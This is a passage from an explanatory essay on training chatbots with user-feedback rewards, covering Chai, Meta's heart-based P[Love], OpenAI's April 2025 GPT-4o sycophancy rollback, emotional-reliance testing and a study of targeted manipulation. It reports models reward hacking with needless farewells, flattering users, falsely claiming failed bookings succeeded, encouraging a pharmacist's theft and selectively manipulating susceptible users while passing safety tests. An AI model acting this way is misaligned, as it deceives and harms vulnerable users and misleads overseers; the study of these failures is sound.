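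The average covers only conversations of up to 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app ended within ten messages, while one in a thousand ran past 5,000. Irvine and colleagues set the limit because a few extreme users can skew an average over such uneven data. The limit is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the heaviest users, for whom emotional dependence is most plausible. It is therefore unknown whether the reward model prolonged the longest conversations.

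### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai also followed new users for thirty days, comparing three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue. The second predicted whether the user would press a "retry" button to get a different reply. The third predicted whether the user would continue and not retry.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
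|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The rise in retention of more than 30 percent therefore came from the combined label. (It is a relative rise. If 10 percent of users would otherwise have remained after a month, 13 percent did. Chai did not publish the underlying share.)

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the summary's explanation that retention rose because conversations got longer. The label that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, and the retry label, which barely lengthened them, had twice that effect. This is probably because pressing "retry" is a complaint about one particular reply, whereas users send another message for many reasons. The star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies helped more than pursuing the best ones. Users gave the top rating of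 four stars 84 percent of the time, and a reward model that predicted four stars made almost no difference to conversation length. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9 or 10 percent.

This is mildly good news about commercial incentives, since a company that wants users to return next month has some reason not to maximise the length of each conversation. But retention is still a measure of engagement, and it includes users who return because they are dependent.

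Irvine and colleagues don't describe how the winning replies differed from the rest, but later research on text chat suggests what a model might learn from conversation length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. People who are already attached may both flirt more and write more, so these findings don't show that romance keeps people talking. A reward model trained on conversation length would still learn from the correlation and score such messages highly.

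### Meta: predicting a heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard method of training on paid annotators' choices. Because annotators follow written guidelines, this method optimises for preferences that researchers have defined, while the people who use the product have their own goals, contexts and values. The argument is a serious one, because an annotator can check whether a birthday message is grammatical and kind, but only the sender knows whether it sounds like something they would say to their sister.

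Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the last condition, they checked which first-day reactions predicted that a user would still be active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for first-day usage. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. If 20 percent of users normally stay, 8 percent higher odds means that a little over 21 percent do. The link is small, and it is a correlation between people. Those who like the chatbot give more hearts and also come back, so the result doesn't show that training a model to collect hearts will bring anyone back.

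Users give hearts to about 0.1 percent of replies. Han and colleagues raised that share to 10 percent in their training set of one million examples. The reward model, called P[Love], takes up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the reply, and estimates the probability that the reply will receive a heart. Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher about 85 percent of the time.

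Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict how users would react to new models. They had ten earlier chat models answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tried that model on live users. The correlation was 0.95. They suggest using the score, along with other checks, to block releases that users would like less. However, none of the ten models had been trained directly for hearts, and a score that predicts behaviour well can stop doing so once models are optimised against it, which was the next step.

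Meta trained three models from Llama 3 70B on three tasks (helpfulness, safety and hearts), each with its own prompts and reward model. Each task had a weight that determined how much it counted in training as a whole. The models differed only in the weight for hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each reply was scored only by the reward model for its task. On a hearts prompt, the model drafted four replies, P[Love] alone determined the winner, and the model learned from that result.

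Meta then randomly assigned live users to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

In a million replies, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the middle model 1,097 and the most heavily tuned model 1,280. The larger gain is well outside the range of chance, but the smaller one is only just outside it, with a 95 percent interval from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent. More than 99.8 percent of replies from even the most heavily tuned model got no heart, so the training changed every user's chatbot based on reactions that users rarely give.

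The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave the most hearts. Replies did not get longer, but they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. It also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

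### What the hearts cost

Han and colleagues write in the paper's summary that the training raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous. They report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the middle model and 16 percent for the most heavily tuned one. These percentages mean little, because only differences between reward scores count. If the scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the most heavily tuned model's drop of 0.25 means that the helpfulness model gives the baseline's reply about a 56 percent chance of being preferred. The middle model's drop of 0.07 means about 52 percent, so the loss was real but modest in both cases. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both models.

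The most heavily tuned model also began ending conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. People often give a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. P[Love] learned this association, so tuning the chat model against it rewarded farewells. In one example, the user says hello, and the model replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times and gets a new farewell each time.

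Han and colleagues classify this as reward hacking and report no visible sign of it in the middle model. But the use of "bye" nearly tripled in that model too, and both tuned models asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One sample conversation shows why fewer questions could matter. A user says that their day is going badly. Both replies offer to listen, but the baseline's ends by asking "What's on your mind?", while the one P[Love] scores higher omits the question, adds that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources. Such a list can be right for someone in danger, but it can feel dismissive to someone who has just had a bad day.

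Treating hearts and helpfulness as separate tasks probably made the problem worse. The helpfulness model did not score responses to the prompts used for hearts, so a pointless farewell was not penalized. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow "bye" when the user is leaving.

### A longer conversation or a warmer goodbye

Chai's label and Meta's heart both stand in for user satisfaction, but they reward opposite behavior. Chai's rule counts the final reply of a conversation as a failure, however kind it was, so a farewell is about the worst thing a bot can say, while under Meta's it is one of the best. The man in the first section, who was talking to his assistant at one in the morning before a presentation, would probably get another question from a model trained on conversation length and a loving good night from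 one trained on hearts. The good night is better for him, but only by luck, because the same model might have said it at nine in the evening, before he had explained what was wrong.

So the choice of signal matters a great deal, and a developer can't settle it by saying that users should decide, because users produced both signals. A defender could reply that both companies did give people something they wanted, since fewer people pressed "retry" and more gave hearts. Chai also sells entertainment, and people don't usually call a novel harmful because readers stay up to finish it.

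Neither study asked users anything afterwards, so neither has data on loneliness, sleep, relationships, emotional dependence or whether people acted on what they had read. Chai did not report any check on the safety of the replies. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted retention but did not report whether retention rose when hearts did. Neither company compared vulnerable users with others, though training on approval can produce behaviour aimed at the most susceptible people, as a later section explains.

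### Annotators again

A different team at Meta was later much less enthusiastic about training on user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The team built reward models for hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user continued within ten minutes, but judged such models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward instead.

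Some of their reasons would apply to almost any reaction. People give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. People also react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that followed OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data, the subject of the next section. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, also attract a different mix of reactions than others do, so a reward model can score well by recognising the topic without judging the reply.

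The team still used two signals, continuing and thumbs-up, to rank candidate replies for the training data. This puts less pressure on the reward model, but any reward model can fail if pushed too far. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7 percent of prompts from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but on only 43.7 percent of internal prompts. In live tests, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning that the score may be unreliable.

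Meta still aimed for engagement after it returned to annotators. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each version by engagement in week-long live tests. Seven of the eight versions released to the public did better than the one before, the best by 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them. In a small comparison, the annotator-based reward model's results also largely matched those of the models that predicted whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up. These findings weaken the earlier paper's case against annotators, at least for entertainment, where they seem to have a fair idea of what users like. Hiring annotators does not prevent a company from optimising for engagement if it asks them to judge engagement.

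A more promising alternative is to use what people say in their next message. Chai's rule counts any further message as a success, including "no, that's wrong". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, another text-based study, builds on the fact that a model can often correct its answer after seeing the user's objection. It trains the model to give the corrected kind of answer without the objection. Objections can show what was wrong with an answer, which hearts and message counts can't, but users can also object to things that are true.

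### Learning from spoken conversations

The nearest equivalent in speech comes from Kyutai, a French laboratory that makes Moshi, an open full-duplex speech-to-speech model. For *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) had many people talk to Moshi about whatever they liked. They transcribed the users' speech with the timing of each word, then deleted the users' recordings for privacy. A text model, Mistral Large 2, flagged replies in the transcripts that were unhelpful, unsafe, false, badly timed or otherwise poor. If the problem was what Moshi said, the model wrote a better reply. If Moshi had interrupted the user, the preferred version was often the same reply, delayed until the user had finished. A speech synthesiser then turned the new replies and the users' side of the conversation back into sound.

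This produced more than 150,000 pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In 57 percent of the pairs, the only problem was timing, which a developer who looked only at the words would have missed. In most of these cases, Moshi had failed to answer rather than interrupting.

Wu and colleagues trained Moshi on the pairs without building a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses the formula for the best possible model from the first section. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for both replies and so cancels. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

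$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

and training adjusts $\pi$ to make the recorded preferences likely. In practice, Wu and colleagues adjusted for the length of replies and counted only the probabilities of Moshi's text, which includes blanks that keep the words in time with the sound. Including the audio made its answers less accurate. The training could therefore change what Moshi said and when, but had little direct hold on how it sounded.

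Moshi's average accuracy on spoken questions rose from 36.1 to 39.2 percent, and its average safety score rose from 70.9 to 77.8. It also became more talkative, producing about 51 words before a long pause, up from 21. Training only on the examples where it had stayed silent raised this to 88 words. This resembles the "bye" problem, because the model had learned to favor speaking over silence. People who rated transcripts of new conversations found the trained version more engaging at every length tested. They also found it more coherent and relevant in conversations of about thirty seconds, but results were mixed in longer ones.

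Wu and colleagues point out that live conversations contain many signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, in the sound as well as the words, but their method used none of them as labels. Instead, an AI judge decided which replies were bad after the users' sighs and laughs had been removed. This protected privacy, but it makes the study a poor guide to what would happen if a developer rewarded those sounds directly. No one seems to have published a spoken version of the Chai or Meta experiment that uses live users' reactions as the reward.

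Researchers are building reward models for the sound of speech, mostly from sources other than user reactions. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, use AI feedback on meaning, audio quality and consistency of emotion. Rewarding one of these qualities improved mainly that quality, while rewarding them together improved both meaning and naturalness. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) scores meaning and timing separately because it found the usual automatic measures too superficial to train on. *SDiaReward* (2026) learns from pairs of spoken dialogues and seems to measure how expressive one is relative to another, but its scores vary by type of recording, so a high score for one type may be ordinary for another.

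*EchoChat* (2026) comes closest to rewarding empathy itself. Its reward model gives a spoken reply up to five points for the empathy of its content, and a yes or no for whether the voice suits the emotion that the system has inferred in the user. A mournful reply could therefore earn full marks even if the system has mistaken tiredness for grief. The researchers generated the training examples, including mismatched ones in which a synthetic voice has the wrong emotion for the situation.

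## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user ratings happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started flattering people. OpenAI didn't mention voice in its explanations, and nearly all the evidence about the incident and its aftermath comes from text chat.

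### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI made no announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Users found that the chatbot praised them too readily and reinforced whatever they were feeling, including doubt and anger. In one experiment it applauded acute psychotic episodes, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

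By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was quick because it required no retraining, but it only partly fixed the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "missed the mark" with the update.

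### How ratings could tip the balance

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, called this explanation relatively thin. OpenAI published a second, much more detailed one on 2 May.

The company believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but a simple model shows how this could happen. If ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined reward is

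$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{ratings}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while ratings score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. The flattering reply then leads by

$$-0.2\,(1-w) + 0.3\,w = 0.5\,w - 0.2$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds 0.4. The choice flips when ratings carry more than 40 percent of the weight, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply.

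Behaviour changes more sharply around that point when the penalty for drifting is weaker. The model from the first section flatters people 10 percent of the time before this stage. With a very weak penalty, $\beta = 0.02$, training reduces that to under 1 percent if ratings carry 30 percent of the weight, but raises it to about 58 percent if they carry 50 percent.

The tipping point also varies by subject. If a question has a checkable answer and the primary reward scores the correct one 0.9 higher, ratings would need more than 75 percent of the weight to outweigh it. If the user wants an opinion on a poem and the primary reward scores a frank answer only 0.1 higher, 25 percent is enough. A model could therefore begin to overpraise people's poems and business plans while its maths and coding scores stayed the same.

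OpenAI also thinks several changes may have combined to cause the problem. Besides the new reward, the update included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. To use invented numbers again, suppose the frank reply leads by 0.05 and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.03. The frank reply would still lead after either change alone, but would fall behind after both.

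Memory lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations when it writes a reply. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder was more confident than OpenAI, writing in its summary that memory "made the effect even stronger".

OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The company called it an early assessment, and neither account compares the faulty model with one trained without the ratings, which would test the explanation directly. Meta's experiment with three weights on hearts, described in the previous section, is better evidence that the weight on user reactions matters, because the models differed only in that weight. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

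It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used them this way before, since it had collected them for years. In its first account, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its ordinary method, but in its second it described the reward based on that feedback as an addition. Perhaps it had previously used the ratings less directly.

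### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff then talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

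The update generally did well on the automated tests that a model had to pass, but none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects the user's mood back, but this work was not yet part of the release process. In 2024, while testing GPT‑4o's spoken conversation, the company had already seen users form emotional bonds with the model, and one user told the model, "This is our last day together," according to AllSides (2024). OpenAI warned then that an assistant that remembers details about its user could encourage dependence.

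The A/B test was also encouraging, but to catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The ratings were also part of the new training reward, so a model trained to collect thumbs-ups was likely to do well on them whether or not its replies were good. Side-by-side choices were a little more independent, but they also reflect what people like on first reading.

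Some expert testers noticed that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed the unease of these few people against good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, and a company that blocked every update that felt odd to somebody would also block good ones. But the testers' judgment was the only check that didn't depend on the existing tests or on users' first impressions, so it deserved more weight than the number who complained would suggest.

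Within days of the full release, users complained that the model praised good and bad ideas alike, even though users in the A/B test had liked it. The test mostly recorded reactions to individual replies, while people using the released version could also compare conversations and describe the problem in their own words.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises address the decision that OpenAI regretted, but outsiders can't easily check whether testers' unease has since blocked a release.

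In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to revise its use of feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a sensible response to a failure that OpenAI blamed on short-term feedback, but the company did not define long-term satisfaction, which could mean users' satisfaction on later reflection or merely retention. The longer account doesn't mention the promise. Even a careful measure of long-term satisfaction has a weakness, because a chatbot can influence what its users come to want, as the next section explains.

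OpenAI also planned to let people choose among several default personalities, reasoning that no single default could suit 500 million people. This would respect differences in taste and help someone who wants blunt answers. But people could also choose flattery, so OpenAI would still have to decide how flattering any of the personalities may be.

### Newer tests and scores

GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI claims that GPT‑5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. This seems to be OpenAI's latest overall figure for sycophancy. The two system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) for GPT‑5.6, from July and August 2026, have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may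 well test for it internally, but readers of those cards can't tell whether the newer models flatter people more or less than GPT‑5 did.

OpenAI publishes more about emotional reliance, its term for something close to emotional dependence. It introduced a test for it in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits that work with reducing unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI reported that, on the new test, the share of replies that complied with its policy rose from 0.507 for the August version of the default model to 0.976 for the October version. Another language model graded the replies. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the August score doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong. With GPT‑5.1, OpenAI made the test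 part of its standard review before release.

A later version uses simulated users. A model plays a person who draws the chatbot into a long conversation and changes course depending on what it replies. A grader then checks every message from the chatbot, where earlier tests checked only the last one. This suits the problem better, since dependence is more likely to grow over a long exchange than in a single answer. These are the scores of ChatGPT's recent default models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card:

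| Model | Emotional reliance score | Messages breaking policy, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 13 |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 35 |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 12 |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 11 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 39 |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 35 |

Failures in the last column more than tripled between the June model and the two that replaced it, although the scores all look high. OpenAI describes GPT‑5.6 Sol as largely comparable to the June model and reports a statistically significant decline only on self-harm. In May, OpenAI also described GPT‑5.5 Instant's lower score on emotional reliance as insignificant. If a rise in failures this large could be due to chance, the test is probably too small or too noisy to detect a moderate decline.

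OpenAI adds that an experiment with live users found no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm. A live test in April 2025 had also produced reassuring results. The newer experiment appears to have measured undesirable replies rather than approval, which makes it much more relevant, but OpenAI did not publish the numbers. The company plans to investigate why the live and simulated results differ.

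The models that reason before answering have not improved steadily either. Their scores rose from 0.857 for GPT‑5.1 to 0.985 for GPT‑5.4, fell to 0.915 for GPT‑5.5 and recovered to 0.953 for GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has the newest results, reports that Astra, the most capable model, did better than GPT‑5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both in the simulated conversations and in a separate test for users under 18. The cheaper GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna scored about the same as their predecessors in the simulated conversations.

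All these scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own policy that a chatbot should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the tests for measuring only whether the model broke the rules. A chatbot could follow the rules in every message and still be so agreeable that a user stopped calling their friends.

Outside evidence also points to improvement. Digital Trends mentions a study involving researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT‑5.2 was substantially safer than GPT‑4o. It also cites Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which found GPT‑5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Some users insist that the flattery is as bad as ever, but TechRadar's "ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless" reaches a different conclusion after five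 informal tests.

ChatGPT's everyday advice may be harder to fix than its responses to crises. According to internal OpenAI documents reported by The New York Times and cited in The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь*, about 15 percent of conversations concern life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's relationship advice sometimes strengthened the user's initial emotional reaction instead of helping them step back. The company has since worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop a test that covers relationships and ordinary stress as well as emergencies.

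These results don't carry over to speech. The August card has no audio test, and when OpenAI simulated the release of GPT‑5.6 Sol on past conversations, it left out any that included more than text. GPT‑Live's score of 0.82, mentioned in the first section, comes from a separate card, and OpenAI warns against comparing cards directly because its tests and graders change. The score therefore doesn't establish that the voice model is worse than the text models, or show whether a warm voice makes the same words more likely to foster dependence.

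### The withdrawal of GPT‑4o

After the rollback, people kept using an earlier version of GPT‑4o, and some were very fond of it. OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes nonpaying users, who had no access to the model, the share among people who could choose it was higher. Developers could still use the model in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

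The #keep4o campaign opposed the withdrawal, and its petition gathered almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* (2026). *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that one woman told the BBC the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears. Users in China organised too, although ChatGPT is blocked there.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the first withdrawal. More than 33 percent described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22 percent as a companion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion*. People who post about losing a chatbot probably care more about it than most users do, so these figures don't represent GPT‑4o's users in general.

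The protests can be read as a sign of emotional dependence. Users felt real distress after being separated from the chatbot, which fits half of the definition used here. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a psychologist who attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones". GPT‑4o also had a reputation for pleasing people even without the April update, and several lawsuits name it, as a later section describes. On this reading, users' wish to keep the model is a symptom of dependence and a poor reason to keep it.

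The other reading is that people had lost something good. OpenAI itself reported that subscribers valued GPT‑4o for creative work and preferred its style and warmth. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) complains of broken promises and short notice, much as customers of any discontinued service might. People also grieve when a favourite café closes or a long-running series ends, and few would call them unwell for it. Critics accused OpenAI of hypocrisy for claiming to protect users' mental wellbeing while making many of them miserable.

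The protests don't show whether GPT‑4o benefited its users or made them dependent, because people would be distressed to lose it in either case. It would help to know how they were doing before the withdrawal and a few months after it. Sleeping better and seeing more of their friends without GPT‑4o would suggest dependence, while being lonelier and finding nothing to replace it would suggest a real benefit. There are probably users of both kinds, and a petition can't show how many there are of each.

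OpenAI responded partly by making its newer models more like the one people missed. The company says their feedback helped shape the personalities of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and users can now select a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This makes sense if what people asked for is good for them, but is risky otherwise. Either way, users had reason to want more than the fifteen days' notice they got in 2026, because people who depend on a chatbot need time to find other support, and others need time to finish projects they are working on with it, such as a novel.

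## Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered everybody, so users noticed within days. A model that misbehaved with only a few people would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) reported that training on users' ratings can produce such a model. The study used only simulated users and text conversations.

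### How the experiment worked

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user has a problem such as gambling, drinking or stealing and wants approval to go on | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
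| Booking help | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

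In each round of training, the model held many conversations of one or two replies each. A language model playing the user then rated the replies from 1 to 10. This was usually another copy of Llama, but Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for advice on risky steps because Llama was not realistic enough there. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups, the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and the rest had no effect. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization then made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. It suits this data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas the methods in earlier sections compare pairs. The next round began with the updated model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

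At the start, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her she is only borrowing. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by now, but the ratings caused the behaviour, so a better training method would probably exploit the ratings more effectively.

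Some of the settings were set up to favour bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the risky step enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to find out whether training on ratings could produce manipulation, and the experiment can't show how often it would.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would appreciate a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, like those a chatbot with memory might keep. These might describe a susceptible user as someone who tends to follow suggestions without question,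 and another user as someone who makes their own decisions.

Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users could be manipulated, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.6 from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 0.9 from the susceptible 2 percent and 0.2 from everyone else. The average rewards are

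$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{manipulating everyone:} \quad & 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.2 = 0.214 \\
\text{honesty with everyone:} \quad & 0.600 \\
\text{manipulating only the susceptible:} \quad & 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.6 = 0.606
\end{aligned}
$$

Manipulating only the susceptible 2 percent of users raises the average reward by 0.006. A company would probably overlook such a small gain in an A/B test, or take it for a slight improvement. But the model learns from individual conversations, and manipulation raises the reward by half in conversations with susceptible users. If the model can tell these users from the other 98 percent, training on the others won't counteract the manipulation.

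How well must it tell them apart? If $p$ is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, manipulating that user pays when

$$0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) > 0.6, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

When 2 percent of users are susceptible, a clue has to be about 65 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. When half are susceptible, it has to be only a third more common.

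The notes were an unusually good clue, because Claude had instructions to make the susceptible users sound gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, so it evidently didn't need any notion of gullibility. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

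But in these versions, half of the users were susceptible, so the model didn't need to identify them accurately. The experiment doesn't show whether targeting would emerge if few users were susceptible and the clues were weak, which may be closer to a real product. However, a chatbot that remembers months of conversation could have better clues than a few lines of notes. It also has more information about its users than about paid annotators. A model normally has none about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

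The susceptible users may not be a fixed group, either. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility depended on how a model framed its message, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. The 2 percent could then be people having a bad night, like the sleepless man in the first section.

Williams and colleagues also call the behaviour in therapy talk extreme sycophancy, which is fair because the users had asked for approval. It becomes manipulation, in the sense used here, when the model gives that approval selectively to people who are easily influenced.

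### Remedies that made the problem harder to see

One remedy was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and remove the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tried asking it a general question about harm, giving it written principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

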